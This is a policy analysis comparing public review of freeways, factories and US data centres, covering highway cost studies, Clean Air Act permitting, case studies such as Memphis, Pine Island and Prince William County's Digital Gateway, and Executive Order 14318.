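The best-known evidence on the cost of public participation comes from Leah Brooks, an economist, and Zachary Liscow, a law professor. They estimated construction costs from 1958 to 1993 by matching each state's annual spending on new interstates to the miles that opened. Interstates are useful for comparing costs over time because they are fairly uniform and states built them over several decades. Spending per mile rose from about $8.5 million in 1958–1963 to about $25 million in the 1980s, in 2016 dollars. A companion study, *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?*, dates the start of the steady rise to around 1970.

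Brooks and Liscow concluded that a mile of interstate came to need more labour and materials because states were building more elaborate roads. States had not simply left the hardest sections until last, since slope, water, population density and the mix of states together explained none of the increase in cost per mile. Wages and the price of materials barely rose after inflation, and land was too small a share of the total cost to account for much.

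To test what lay behind this, they compared average costs before and after 1970. For each possible cause, they took its relationship with costs before 1970 and multiplied that by how much the cause changed afterwards:

predicted rise = (extra cost per unit of the factor before 1970) × (change in the factor after 1970)

After adjustment for geography, freeway costs rose by $5.9 million per mile. Growth in family incomes and house prices together accounted for 53 percent of the increase, or about $3.1 million. Richer people may want better roads, or they may be better at getting governments to do what they want.

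The pair's other explanation is what they call "citizen voice", the new laws, court rulings and movements that gave people more power over government projects from the late 1960s. They offered several pieces of evidence:

- The number of court cases per person that mentioned "land use" rose, and this accounted for 38 percent of the increase in costs.
- Income had no clear relationship with the cost of a mile before 1970, but a strong one afterwards, as if richer residents had gained new ways to influence the design.
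- After 1970, the share of miles with elevated sections rose by 28 percent, and a measure of how much the roads wound about rose by 17 percent. Noise walls, which had hardly existed before, became common.
- Members of Congress began to mention the environment much more often when they discussed interstates.

Michigan built one part of Interstate 696 in suburban Detroit in the 1960s with little resistance. Another part, which opened in the 1980s, would have divided a largely Jewish community, and residents fought it for decades. The state eventually put that part below ground level, built three wide plazas over it, added noise walls and footpaths, and hired a rabbi as a consultant. It cost three times as much as the first part.

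This account is plausible, but the statistics are weaker than the example. The lawsuit measure counts every case that mentions land use, not just those about highways. It also overlaps with wealth, so adding lawsuits to incomes and house prices raises the explained share by only 12 points, from 53 to 65 percent. The 2021 paper's introduction puts the share for lawsuits at about a quarter, but its detailed results put it at 38 percent, so the exact figure is uncertain. The paper also acknowledges that its two methods give different results. One uses the relationship between income and costs before 1970 to explain much of the rise, while the other finds no significant relationship in those years.

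The deeper problem is that NEPA, environmental groups, suburban growth and higher expectations about noise and safety all arrived within a few years of each other and affected every state. No group of states kept the old rules for comparison. In the published version, Brooks and Liscow (2023) still describe their evidence on citizen voice as "suggestive". Wiebe (2025), in *Infrastructure costs*, reran the analysis and confirmed that costs had tripled and that neither geography nor input prices explained it. But a replication with the same data cannot establish what caused the rise.

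Higher spending was not necessarily wasteful. A noise wall costs roughly $2 million per mile, and the people living behind it may value it at more than that. Freeways in the early 1960s were cheap partly because their budgets left out the harm to neighbours. But residents with money and lawyers may also have won expensive features that did little for anyone else. Brooks and Liscow say that their data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

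Freeways are a limited guide to data centres because different parties pay. When Detroit's suburbs asked for plazas over the freeway, the federal government covered most of the bill, so Michigan had little reason to refuse. A data centre company would pay for most such demands itself, so it would bargain harder, and it could leave if they became too expensive. Compulsory review would therefore probably add less to the cost of data centres than it may have added to the cost of highways, but it might lead developers to abandon more projects.

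Some researchers think participation could cost less if it happened sooner. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, argued in 2026 that American public transport projects suffer from "inefficient community engagement" and should involve residents earlier. Pedestrian Observations' *How Much Community Outreach Does the Urban Institute Think Italy and Turkey Do?* (2026) objected that Italy and Turkey, two of the countries cited as models, build cheaply with rather top-down decisions and limited citizen involvement. Their low costs are therefore poor evidence that more consultation saves money. Early consultation might still avoid some expensive redesigns, and it would let residents question a project before its builder had committed to it, which the first interstate hearings rarely allowed.

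## Factories: zoning, pollution permits and state review

Factories resemble data centres more closely than freeways or airports do. A private company usually builds a factory on land it has bought from willing sellers, often in an industrial district that allows it by right, and federal money seldom pays for it. Governments have rarely taken land for manufacturers, but in 1981 Detroit cleared a neighbourhood of about 4,000 people, known as Poletown, for a General Motors plant. Michigan's highest court allowed it, then rejected its own reasoning in 2004. Legislatures have mostly not given a factory's neighbours the hearings and studies of alternatives that a freeway's neighbours get. Often, the only formal comment a factory's neighbours can make is on its air pollution permit.

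### Industrial districts

American cities adopted zoning in the early twentieth century partly to keep factories away from homes. In return, manufacturers got districts where they could build without their neighbours' consent. Many codes now separate light industry, such as assembly plants, from heavy industry, such as refineries and chemical works. A heavy plant may need a special-use permit even in an industrial district. Many also limit the noise, vibration, smoke and smell that any plant may send across its property line.

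By-right approval is easier to defend in an industrial district than in most places, because anyone who buys a house beside one can expect a factory from the zoning map. They would have less reason to expect a large data centre. A data centre can qualify as light industry because it gives off little smoke or smell on an ordinary day, and zoning categories rarely account for electricity use. By Nichols's ratios, a data centre of 250,000 square feet would draw about 20 to 50 megawatts, many times what an ordinary assembly plant of that size uses.

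### How a factory gets an air permit

A Clean Air Act programme called New Source Review generally requires a company to get a permit before it builds a factory that will pollute the air. State and local air agencies issue nearly all of these permits, under plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved.

The requirements depend mainly on whether the factory is a "major" or a "minor" source. In areas that meet the national air quality standards, a factory is major if it could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons if it belongs to an industry Congress listed, according to EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026). In areas that fail the standards, the threshold is 100 tons or lower, and in the smoggiest places it can be 10 tons. Agencies apply the test to each pollutant separately, so a factory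 can be major for one and minor for another.

A major permit goes through these steps:

1. The company estimates its emissions, proposes equipment to control them and models the effect on the surrounding air.
2. The agency checks the controls. In an area with clean air the company must use the best technology available, taking cost into account. In a polluted area it must reach the lowest achievable emission rate and usually pay for cuts elsewhere.
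3. The agency publishes its analysis and says whether it proposes to approve the factory, normally with a draft permit. It advertises this in the affected area and takes comments for at least 30 days.
4. In an area with clean air, people must also have a chance to appear and speak. They may address the factory's effect on the air, its pollution controls and the alternatives to it.
5. The agency considers the comments, then grants or refuses the permit.

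New Source Review (NSR) permitting often takes a year or more, according to *EPA Proposes New Definition of "Begin Actual Construction" for NSR Permitting* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block.

The Clean Air Act's rules for areas that already have dirty air come closest to a review of whether a factory belongs on its site. A company that wants to build in such an area must analyse other sites, sizes and production methods, and show that the factory's benefits significantly outweigh its environmental and social harm. Residents can challenge that analysis in their comments, but the agency decides whether it is good enough.

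### Staying below the threshold

Agencies classify a factory by its potential emissions, normally what it would emit if it ran at full capacity all year. A company can lower that figure by accepting an enforceable limit, for instance on hours or fuel. Regulators call the result a "synthetic minor" source.

Suppose a factory would emit 300 tons of nitrogen oxides if it ran all 8,760 hours of the year, and the threshold is 250 tons. If the company agrees to run it no more than 7,000 hours, its potential emissions fall to about 240 tons and it becomes a minor source. The neighbours get somewhat cleaner air than they would without the limit, but they lose the statutory right to speak in person, and the company may not have to install the best controls.

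Federal rules dating from 1973 still give people 30 days to comment on minor permits, but many agencies have not followed them. EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026) describes meetings EPA held with state and local agencies in 2022 and 2023. Some agencies invited comments on every minor permit, some only on certain kinds, such as permits for synthetic minor sources, and some on none. Many agencies were surprised to hear that the federal rules covered every minor permit.

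Some agencies also use a "permit-by-rule", which works much like by-right zoning. The agency sets conditions once for a class of equipment, usually after inviting public comment. A company then shows that its equipment qualifies, and the public gets no separate comment period.

In July 2026 EPA proposed to drop the federal comment requirement for minor sources and let each state decide. It argued that Congress had required public participation for major sources but had not mentioned it for minor ones. Agencies had told EPA that they were short of staff and that the few comments they received on minor permits were mostly not useful. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that EPA had not published the data behind such claims. The agencies' experience is also a poor guide to contentious projects, since people who ignore a small boiler may have a lot to say about a field of diesel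 generators.

The proposal drew more than 4,200 comments (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback*), and EPA had not made it final by 28 November (Johansson, 2026, *Title V and the Public Health Role of Permit Plans*). A final rule would not require any state to change. A state that wanted to cut back public comment would first have to hold a hearing on the change and get EPA's approval, so residents' rights would depend more on where they live.

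A later check on these permits may also be getting weaker. Larger factories need a separate operating permit, and EPA warned states in July that it might have to re-examine a construction permit at that stage if the public had never had a chance to comment on it. But Johansson writes that, under a rule in force since 26 October 2026, opponents generally can't use the operating permit process to contest the construction permit. Many minor sources never need an operating permit.

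### Building before the permit arrives

Public comments have the most influence before construction begins. Since 1980, EPA rules have let a company clear and level land and order equipment before it has a major permit, but not lay foundations or underground pipes for anything that will emit pollution. EPA officials explained in 1978 that they wanted to avoid a "white elephant", a finished structure standing idle because the agency had refused the permit. In 1996, EPA added that once a company had "equity in the ground", it could be harder for agencies to refuse the permit and for citizens to challenge it afterwards.

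EPA has since moved away from that position. In September 2025 it told the air agency in Maricopa County, Arizona, that the county could let the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC build the core and shell of a factory before the company had a permit, provided the work didn't include polluting equipment or its foundations or pipes. In May 2026 EPA proposed a similar rule for the whole country, covering concrete pads, utility connections and some types of building. It had not finalized the rule by early December.

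EPA now argues that the Clean Air Act restricts the building of things that pollute and was not meant to stop companies from spending money early. Companies that build early do so at their own risk, because the agency can still refuse the permit. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected in June in its *Comments on EPA's Proposed Rule* (2026). Even if EPA's reading of the statute is correct, the old worry remains that officials will feel pressure to approve a permit for a finished building, since refusing would leave the building empty. Pennsylvania's township supervisors described the same pressure on local officials once work has begun.

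EPA's proposal to loosen air permitting could matter more for data centres than for factories, and Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026) presented it as a way to build AI data centres faster. Most of a data centre emits nothing on site, so under the proposal a company could finish the halls and install the servers before it had a permit for the generators. Under an interpretation that EPA adopted in 1986, a company needed the permit before starting any part of a project that could not serve its purpose without the polluting equipment. However, the proposal mainly concerns major sources. If a data centre keeps its generators' emissions below the major-source threshold, how early it can start building depends largely on state rules.

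### The full review of Micron's plant in New York

A few factories go through a review as thorough as a new freeway's. In October 2022 the chipmaker Micron announced that it would build up to four factories in Clay, a town near Syracuse, and spend as much as $100 billion over about 20 years. The project needed reviews under both state and federal law.

New York's law applied because the Onondaga County Industrial Development Agency, which had assembled the site and was offering tax relief, had to make its own decisions about the project. NEPA applied because the Department of Commerce was subsidising the plant under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which pays companies to make chips in the United States. According to the two agencies' *Draft Environmental Impact Statement for Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project*, they led a joint study, with the Army Corps of Engineers and EPA cooperating. The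 study also covered what regulators call connected actions, such as the utility works needed to serve the plant.

Micron submitted a preliminary draft in December 2024, and the county agency released a draft for public comment on 25 June 2025. The agency accepted the final statement, more than 700 pages long, on 7 November, and the Department of Commerce approved the payments on 16 December, according to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*. The federal decision came more than three years after the announcement but less than six months after the public draft.

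The public radio station WRVO (2025) reported that the final statement also pushed the construction timetable back by at least two years. Micron attributed its new schedule to how long other American chip factories had taken to build, and did not blame the review. The company broke ground in January 2026. That month a residents' group and Jobs to Move America, a labour advocacy group, asked a state court to annul the county's acceptance of the study (*Verified Petition*, 2026). In June the state was still inviting comments on Micron's application for a dam safety permit.

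Residents got far more information about Micron than they would about a by-right data centre. But the lead agency for the state review exists to attract industry and had spent years preparing the site for a buyer, so it was judging the effects of a project it had worked to bring to the county. A state highway department is in a similar position when it takes over the federal role in reviewing its own roads.

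Congress has made such reviews less common. The Building Chips in America Act, which President Biden signed in October 2024, exempts a CHIPS Act subsidy from NEPA in any of three cases: the company had started building by the end of 2024, the subsidy is only a loan or loan guarantee, or the grant is no more than 10 percent of the project's cost. Supporters said a new federal study would delay plants that the country needed and that already had to meet state and federal pollution rules. The exemption weakens the principle, also applied to highways, that a builder who takes public money should have to justify the project in public.

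The exemption did not spare Micron a full environmental study, because it covers only the subsidy and the company also needed an Army Corps permit to fill wetlands on the Clay site. New York's review law applied in any case. In a state without such a law, a subsidised chip plant on a site without wetlands could now avoid a full environmental study.

### Gotion and the recall in Green Charter Township

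In 2022 Gotion, the American subsidiary of a Chinese battery company, chose a site near Big Rapids, Michigan, for a $2.4 billion plant to make battery materials. It promised about 2,350 jobs, roughly four to nine times as many as the hypothetical 250-megawatt data centre would provide. The state offered large grants and a long tax exemption, and the board of Green Charter Township supported the plant.

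Many residents opposed the plant, worried about pollution of the Muskegon River and the parent company's ties to China. The area's congressman, John Moolenaar, who now supports local moratoriums on data centres, also campaigned against it. Residents had no vote on the plant itself, so they petitioned to recall the officials who had backed it. In November 2023 voters removed all five board members on the ballot.

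After a recall changed who governed the township, the new board withdrew the township's support and its consent to a water line for the site. But the old board had signed a development agreement, and Gotion sued to enforce it. In May 2024 a federal judge ordered the township to honour the agreement while the case continued.

Gotion still did not build the plant. In 2025 Michigan declared that the company had abandoned the project and was in default on its grant. Gotion blamed the township and the litigation. The recall probably contributed by delaying the project and making the site riskier, but demand for electric vehicles had also grown more slowly than carmakers expected, and national politicians had become more hostile to Chinese battery firms. The case is evidence against the view that more jobs would settle the argument over data centres.

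### Tesla and the advisory vote in Grünheide

Grünheide is a municipality of about 9,000 people in a wooded area southeast of Berlin. Tesla started clearing forest there for a car factory in early 2020 and built it under a series of provisional permissions. German law allows this if the authorities expect to approve the project, but the company must restore the site if they refuse. The state of Brandenburg granted the final permit in March 2022, about two and a half weeks before the factory opened. Objectors had been able to comment and attend hearings, but by the time the state decided, refusal would have meant demolishing a finished factory.

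Tesla later asked to build a freight station, warehouses and other buildings on roughly 100 more hectares of forest. The expansion required a new local development plan, which the elected council could refuse. Before the council decided, the municipality polled residents, who voted against the plan by 3,499 to 1,882 in February 2024.

The residents' vote was only advisory, but it led Tesla and the municipality to cut the amount of forest to be felled by about half. The council approved the smaller plan in May 2024, by 11 votes to 6. Opponents complained that the council had overridden a clear majority. But residents had voted only on the larger plan, so it is hard to know whether most of them still objected to the smaller one.

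Michigan's voters gained control of the township board only after a contract had bound it. Grünheide's vote was not binding, but it took place while Tesla still needed the council's approval, and residents got a smaller expansion.

### Generators and electricity

Factory rules suit some of a data centre's effects quite well. A noise limit at the property line works as well for cooling fans as for stamping presses, and air agencies have long experience regulating diesel engines.

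The annual thresholds in air permits are a poorer fit. Suppose the invented 250-megawatt campus has 100 backup generators, each emitting 30 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. EPA guidance from 1995 suggests assuming that an emergency generator runs for 500 hours a year. At that rate the campus would emit 750 tons a year, making it a major source in an area with clean air. If the company accepts a limit of 100 hours a year for each generator, the total falls to 150 tons and the campus becomes a minor source. This limit is realistic because backup generators mostly run for tests. In a long power cut, however, all 100 could run at once and emit 1.5 tons an hour. An agency can check short bursts against hourly air standards, but the yearly total largely determines how much say the neighbours get. Oil & Gas Watch's *Under Trump plan, states could slash public participation for many air permits*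 (2026) pointed out that minor sources could include data centres' diesel generators, so EPA's July proposal could end the comment period for a campus like this one.

The larger gap in air review is the pollution from generating a data centre's electricity, because the agency that reviews the campus looks only at its on-site generators. An aluminium smelter can also draw hundreds of megawatts, but its own stacks usually release enough pollution to require a major permit, and aluminium smelting is one of the industries with the lower 100-ton threshold. A data centre with the same demand causes most of its air pollution at power plants elsewhere. Those plants have their own permits, and people near them may not know that the plants are running more because of a new campus.

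This changes if the company builds a power plant on the site, as some now do with gas turbines, because the plant's emissions count towards the threshold. But a plant with no connection to the public grid falls outside the federal acid rain programme, according to July guidance from EPA (2026).

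## How data centres have been approved with little public review in the United States

American law has no general exemption from public review for data centres. When one has been approved with little review, it was usually because officials applied rules written for other kinds of building, or because the public heard about the project after the main decision. There seems to be no national count of such cases, and the best documented are those that ended in protests or lawsuits.

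### Gas turbines in Memphis

A company that builds its own power plant beside a data centre can sometimes run it before the neighbours have any formal say. In the summer of 2024 xAI opened a data centre in a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis and powered much of it with portable gas turbines. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits there, said that turbines on site for less than a year needed no permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center disagreed. The following spring it counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs and estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

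xAI applied for a permit in January 2025, and the department held a hearing in April, when turbines had been running for most of a year. In July it approved 15 turbines and capped their nitrogen oxides at about 87 tons a year. That is far below the 250-ton threshold for a major source, so the department could treat the plant as a minor one. The permit did bring limits that the neighbours had not had before. But people at the hearing were commenting on a power plant that already existed, which is the situation EPA once tried to prevent by restricting construction before a permit.

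### Zoning codes written for other buildings

*State Intervention in Local Zoning* (De Boer, 2026) observes that states try to attract data centres with tax incentives but mostly leave their siting to local zoning codes, which planners designed for much less demanding uses. Where a code does not mention data centres, an official decides which listed use is closest, and that decision can determine whether there is a hearing. In 2000, Loudoun County's zoning administrator classed them as offices. Neighbouring Fairfax County long treated them as telecommunications facilities, according to JD Supra, until it wrote specific rules for them in 2024.

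Naming data centres in the zoning code does not necessarily lead to more review. Loudoun County later adopted an ordinance that permitted them in office parks, research parks and several industrial districts, and allowed taller buildings in one of those districts (Bisnow's *Loudoun County Data Centers Surge*). When residents complained about the number of new buildings, the county published a message explaining that its ordinances allowed some data centres by right.

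By early 2025 only three districts in Loudoun County still allowed data centres by right, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). On 18 March 2025 the board of supervisors voted 7 to 2 to end by-right approval. A new data centre there now needs a special exception, a discretionary permit that requires hearings before both the planning commission and the board. The board exempted some applications filed before 12 February 2025, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*, so data centres could still be built without a public hearing for years.

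The first decision was a staff interpretation, but elected supervisors later chose to adopt the ordinance because they wanted the industry and the tax revenue, so not all of this was a loophole. Residents could have objected at that point, though few people follow a change to a zoning table as closely as a plan for the field behind their house.

### Counties that have no zoning power

Much of rural Texas has no zoning, because counties generally cannot zone land outside city limits. They can regulate matters such as subdivisions, roads and building in flood plains. A developer who buys land in these areas may need a state air permit and a grid connection, but no elected local body has to approve the use of the site for a data centre.

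Commissioners in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, rejected a moratorium on data centres by 3 votes to 2 in February 2026, after a state senator warned that counties had no authority to adopt one. People living near a noisy Bitcoin mine in the county had already tried to found their own town, because a town would have had more power to regulate than the county. Voters in the proposed town rejected the plan in November 2025.

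A factory on the same unzoned land in Texas would also escape local review, so review there is light for buildings in general. The lack of zoning affects data centres more because their developers often look for big rural sites near power lines and gas pipelines.

### A state authority in Box Elder County

In Utah, the Military Installation Development Authority controls land use in place of the county inside its project areas. It can also keep much of the growth in property tax there to pay for development. The legislature created the authority in 2007 to develop land connected with the armed forces, and state leaders appoint most of its board.

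The data centre project in Box Elder County, on about 40,000 acres, uses this arrangement. The county commissioners voted by video call on 4 May 2026 to give the county's consent. Unlike a Texas county, Box Elder could have refused. The project's planned services to the military gave the authority a reason to be involved. But the commissioners were consenting to more than a single building plan, because many later decisions go to an appointed board that Box Elder's voters cannot remove. Under an ordinary rezoning, a developer that wants to change its project substantially usually has to return to the elected board. The public hearing on the county's consent therefore mattered more than a hearing on a single campus would.

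### No federal decision beside a national battlefield

The Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, shows that a data centre's size and location matter little under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Two developers, QTS and Compass Datacenters, wanted to build as many as 37 data centres, totalling about 22 million square feet, on about 1,760 acres next to Manassas National Battlefield Park, the site of two Civil War battles. The rezoning they needed was a county decision, so NEPA, which covers federal actions, did not apply. The superintendent of the federal park wrote to the county to object but had no power over the outcome.

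Virginia, like most states, has no general law requiring counties to study the environmental effects of private projects. Britschgi thinks these states have managed well enough without one. He points out that environmental review laws mostly impose procedures, while separate laws regulate air and water, and zoning controls density and use. This describes an ordinary building on an ordinary site fairly, but it works less well for a cluster of 37 data centres, because each of those laws deals with one kind of effect and nobody has to assess the combined effects of the power lines, generators and water demand before the county votes.

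### One study for a whole area in Minnesota

Minnesota's environmental review law lets a city study an area instead of a specific project. Under an Alternative Urban Areawide Review, the city considers a range of possible development on a tract of land and plans how to limit the effects. A later project that fits those assumptions generally needs no study of its own. Henderson (2026), in *A Case Study in Data Center Development*, counted at least eight planned hyperscale projects that had used this method.

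The rules allow a single study to cover several possible developments, which makes sense for homes, shops, warehouses and light industry. If 20 warehouses may be built over ten years, one study of their combined traffic is cheaper than 20 small ones and probably more useful. This method works poorly when one very large customer will take most of the site, because the city can describe such a wide range of scenarios that residents cannot tell what they are commenting on.

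North Mankato approved a review of a 4-million-square-foot "technology park" in 2025. The review did not mention data centres, but its traffic analysis used the land-use code that planners commonly apply to them, according to *Data Centers*, a page by the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, which sued over the review. City staff told the council that no data centre project was before them. Days later, documents released through a public-records request showed that the city was pursuing one there. The project stalled and the group dropped its lawsuit.

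Pine Island, a city of about 3,600 people, used the same method for Project Skyway, a 482-acre development. One scenario included up to 3 million square feet of data centres (MPR News' *Lawsuit challenges Pine Island’s scrutiny of data center* (2025)). The council approved the study in September 2025, and residents learned only afterwards that Google was behind the proposal. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy argued in court that the city had known of Google's involvement since January 2024. The city replied that Google had not officially committed itself until after the vote. The group also warned in its complaint that developers could claim almost any later data centre fit a study this vague, because the city had not disclosed the study's assumptions (Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (2025)).

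A judge halted construction of Google's data centre in Pine Island, Minnesota, in May 2026, and the parties settled in October. MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026) sets out the terms. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency will supervise a new study of water, energy, noise and light, and every address in the postcode will get a notice about the comment period. Google and the developer, Ryan Companies, cannot build until both the city and the state agency have approved a plan to limit the project's effects. The city's earlier approvals stay in place. Google now faces more review than it probably would have at the start, and the new study began more than a year after the first one finished.

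The settlement left open whether an area-wide study can lawfully cover a hyperscale data centre. In May another judge upheld a review in Lakeville of land that the city said had no identified user (MPR News, 2026). The campaign group, Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, says in *Court Rules Environmental Review Adequate in Lakeville Development* (2026) that earlier plans for a data centre there were inactive, so the case was a weaker test of that question than Pine Island would have been.

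Studying a named project does not guarantee a better result. Faribault, Minnesota, prepared an environmental worksheet, the state's shorter form of review, for a data centre of up to 500,000 square feet and decided that no full study was necessary. In June 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals found that the city had lacked the information to make that decision. According to Bench & Bar of Minnesota (2026), the court ruled that the decision was arbitrary and not supported by substantial evidence. Small cities are judging some of the largest buildings in the state and may not have the engineers to do it. New York and Washington have broadly similar ways of studying a plan before a specific project exists, so this problem could occur there too.

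### Nondisclosure agreements

A nondisclosure agreement is a contract in which officials promise not to reveal a company's name or plans. Any hearing that the law requires must still be held, but because of the agreement, residents may arrive without knowing who will use the building or how much water and power it will need, while officials have been discussing the project for months.

In June 2025, the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted 3–2 to sell and rezone about 290 acres of public land for Project Blue, a data centre campus near Tucson. County officials had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer, and the county had not told the public who would operate the campus. In July, a local news outlet published a county memo that identified the operator as Amazon Web Services. Opposition grew quickly, and in August the Tucson city council refused to annex the site. Annexation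 would have given the campus city water.

Data centre companies ask for confidentiality for the same commercial reasons as factory builders. Landowners raise their prices if they know that Amazon is buying, and a competitor may learn where a company is expanding. These reasons weaken once the company has a site under contract and needs a public vote. They also apply more to the company's name than to the figures for water, electricity and generators, which neighbours most need in order to comment. A county could keep the name secret during early talks and still publish those figures well before the hearing. Minnesota legislators proposed a simpler rule in 2026, a ban on confidentiality agreements between city officials and data centre developers.

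### Executive Order 14318

These routes mostly depend on state and local law. President Trump also tried to shorten the remaining federal reviews with Executive Order 14318, issued on 23 July 2025. The order defines a data centre project as a facility that requires more than 100 megawatts of new electricity for AI. It also covers what such facilities need, including power plants, transmission lines, gas pipelines and chip factories.

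A project qualifies for the order's benefits if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defence, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

An AI data centre that fits the definition automatically passes the 100-megawatt test, so the $500 million test matters mainly for supporting infrastructure. The order as a whole probably also matters mainly for that infrastructure, because an interstate gas pipeline or a power line across federal land usually needs a federal study, while a campus on private land often does not.

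The order shortens reviews mainly through categorical exclusions, which exempt whole classes of action from detailed study. It told agencies to list, within ten days, any exclusions that could help qualifying projects, and told the Council on Environmental Quality to coordinate new ones.

Since 2023, NEPA has not covered federal financial aid if the agency lacks enough control over how the recipient uses it. The order's other change is a presumption that the agency lacks that control if the aid covers less than 50 percent of a project's cost. A company building a $4 billion campus could therefore receive almost $2 billion from the government without the grant itself triggering an environmental study, unless the presumption was rebutted. In 2024, Congress set the corresponding limit for grants to chip factories at 10 percent, or $400 million on a project of that size.

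The 50 percent figure has a weaker legal basis than the chip exemption because the president, not Congress, chose it. The same statute also excludes projects with "no or minimal" federal funding, but 49 percent is more than minimal. An opponent could argue that a large grant with detailed conditions gives an agency substantial control. A subsidised campus that needs an individual wetland permit still comes under NEPA, as with Micron's plant.

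The clearest result so far concerns those wetland permits. The order asked the Army Corps of Engineers to consider whether data centres needed their own nationwide permit. In January 2026 the Corps renewed its existing permits and made data centres eligible for the streamlined programme, according to Willson (2026), in *Army Corps to offer streamlined water permits for data centers*. It did so by adding them to the examples in Nationwide Permit 39, which covers commercial buildings. The list is not exclusive (Sidley, *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications*), so some data centres could probably have used the permit before. The permit generally covers the loss of no more than half an acre of wetland or stream. By May, lobbyists for AI data centres and other industries were asking the Corps to expand the programme (Willson (2026), in *Energy,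 AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits*).

Progress on exclusions is harder to attribute to the order. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) counts 195 categorical exclusions that agencies had adopted since the administration began, but the total covers projects of all kinds. In April 2026 the Council on Environmental Quality issued guidance on using exclusions, under an earlier order about energy. Agencies may already borrow one another's exclusions, and the guidance discourages them from asking for public comment when they do, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It also suggests that an agency may keep using a borrowed exclusion after the agency that wrote it has withdrawn it. A department that subsidised a data centre could therefore rely on an exclusion on which it had never sought public comment.

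The order also told EPA to speed up permits under the Clean Air Act and other laws. The agency's May 2026 proposal to let companies build more before they have an air permit fits that instruction. Under another provision, federal officials may list qualifying projects on a public website that shows the timetable for each federal permit. This would help residents follow a project, but only if it needs federal permits.

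### The Digital Gateway and the missing advertisement

A developer can also lose its project when officials don't follow the required procedure. Prince William County's supervisors met for 27 hours on the Digital Gateway project in December 2023 and listened to more than 17 hours of public comment, but they lost in court because the county had not advertised the meeting properly.

The county had planned newspaper advertisements for 28 November and 5 December, before a hearing on 12 December. The trial judge later found that the first advertisement did not run because the clerk had not confirmed the order. The county then placed advertisements on 2, 5 and 9 December. State law required at least six days between the first and second advertisements, and the county's own ordinance required at least five days between the second and the hearing. The advertisements of 2 and 5 December were too close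 together, and the one of 9 December ran only three days before the hearing. The trial judge also found that the public could not examine the proposed ordinances until 7 December.

One supervisor moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given proper notice, but the motion failed by 5 votes to 3. County staff recommended refusing all three rezonings, partly because the developers had not submitted the exact footprints of the buildings. The developers submitted revised commitments during the night, and staff did not have time to check them thoroughly. The board then approved the rezonings by 4 votes to 3, with one abstention.

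Homeowners and other opponents sued within the 30 days the law allowed. On 31 March, a unanimous Court of Appeals held in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley* (Judge Raphael, 2026) that the rezonings had been void from the start. The county and the developers had argued that the opponents knew about the hearing and that some had spoken at it. The court held that this did not excuse the faulty advertisements, so even people who took part could enforce the notice rules.

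The county and Compass gave up in April 2026. QTS withdrew its appeal to the state's Supreme Court on 2 July and ended the project, as Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026) reported. The county's comprehensive plan still contains the amendment that favoured data centres in the area, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026), but building the same project would require a new rezoning.

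A hearing two or three days later could have met the timing rules if the December advertisements had given the new date. The supervisors may have hurried because a new chair who had opposed the project was due to take office in January. It is therefore hard to say whether proper notice would have saved the Digital Gateway, since a longer delay might have ended the project sooner.

The same court had ruled on the county's plan amendment in 2025, rejecting a claim that supervisors had a legal duty to "listen to and consider" public comments. A Virginia resident can therefore overturn a rezoning because an advertisement appeared on the wrong day, but apparently not because the board ignored what people said. Notice rules are easier for a judge to enforce because a date is either right or wrong. They gave opponents of the Digital Gateway a strong legal challenge without requiring any court to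 decide whether 37 data centres belonged beside a battlefield.

### Freeways, airports, factories and data centres compared

On paper, a data centre gets about the same review as a factory, and much less than a new federally funded freeway or runway. A data centre differs most from a factory in the off-site effect of its electricity demand, which these reviews mostly don't cover. The entries describe typical American projects, and state laws vary.

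| | Freeway | Airport | Factory | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | State highway department | City, county or airport authority | Private company | Private company |
| Whose money | Mostly federal and state | Airport revenue, ticket charges and federal grants | Company's, sometimes with public subsidies | Company's, often with state tax exemptions |
| Compulsory purchase | Yes | Usually, for a public airport | Rarely | Not normally for the campus; usually for the utility's power lines |
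| What triggers environmental review | Federal funding or approval | Federal funding or FAA approval of a layout change | Certain federal permits or subsidies; discretionary approvals in some states | Same as a factory |
| Required hearing | State must hold or offer one for a major project | Opportunity for one on a new airport, new runway or major runway extension | For a rezoning or special-use permit; opportunity for one on some major air permits | Same as a factory |
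| Pollution permits | Usually no air permit for traffic; wetland permit if needed | Usually no air permit for aircraft; permits for some ground equipment and runoff | Air permit, major or minor; others depend on the process | Air permit for generators, often minor; possibly major with an on-site power plant |
| Who can refuse | State; federal agency, by withholding funds or approval; regional planning board, by leaving it out of the spending programme; cities in a few states | The airport's owner; FAA, by withholding funds or a required approval | Local board, if approval is discretionary; permit agencies, if it fails their standards | Same as a factory; in a by-right district, officials must approve a plan that meets the code |

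## Why data centres now face restrictions of their own

For most of the industry's history, an American data centre needed much the same approvals as a factory on the same site. Since about 2025, many local governments and several states have adopted rules that apply to data centres but not to factories or warehouses of similar size.

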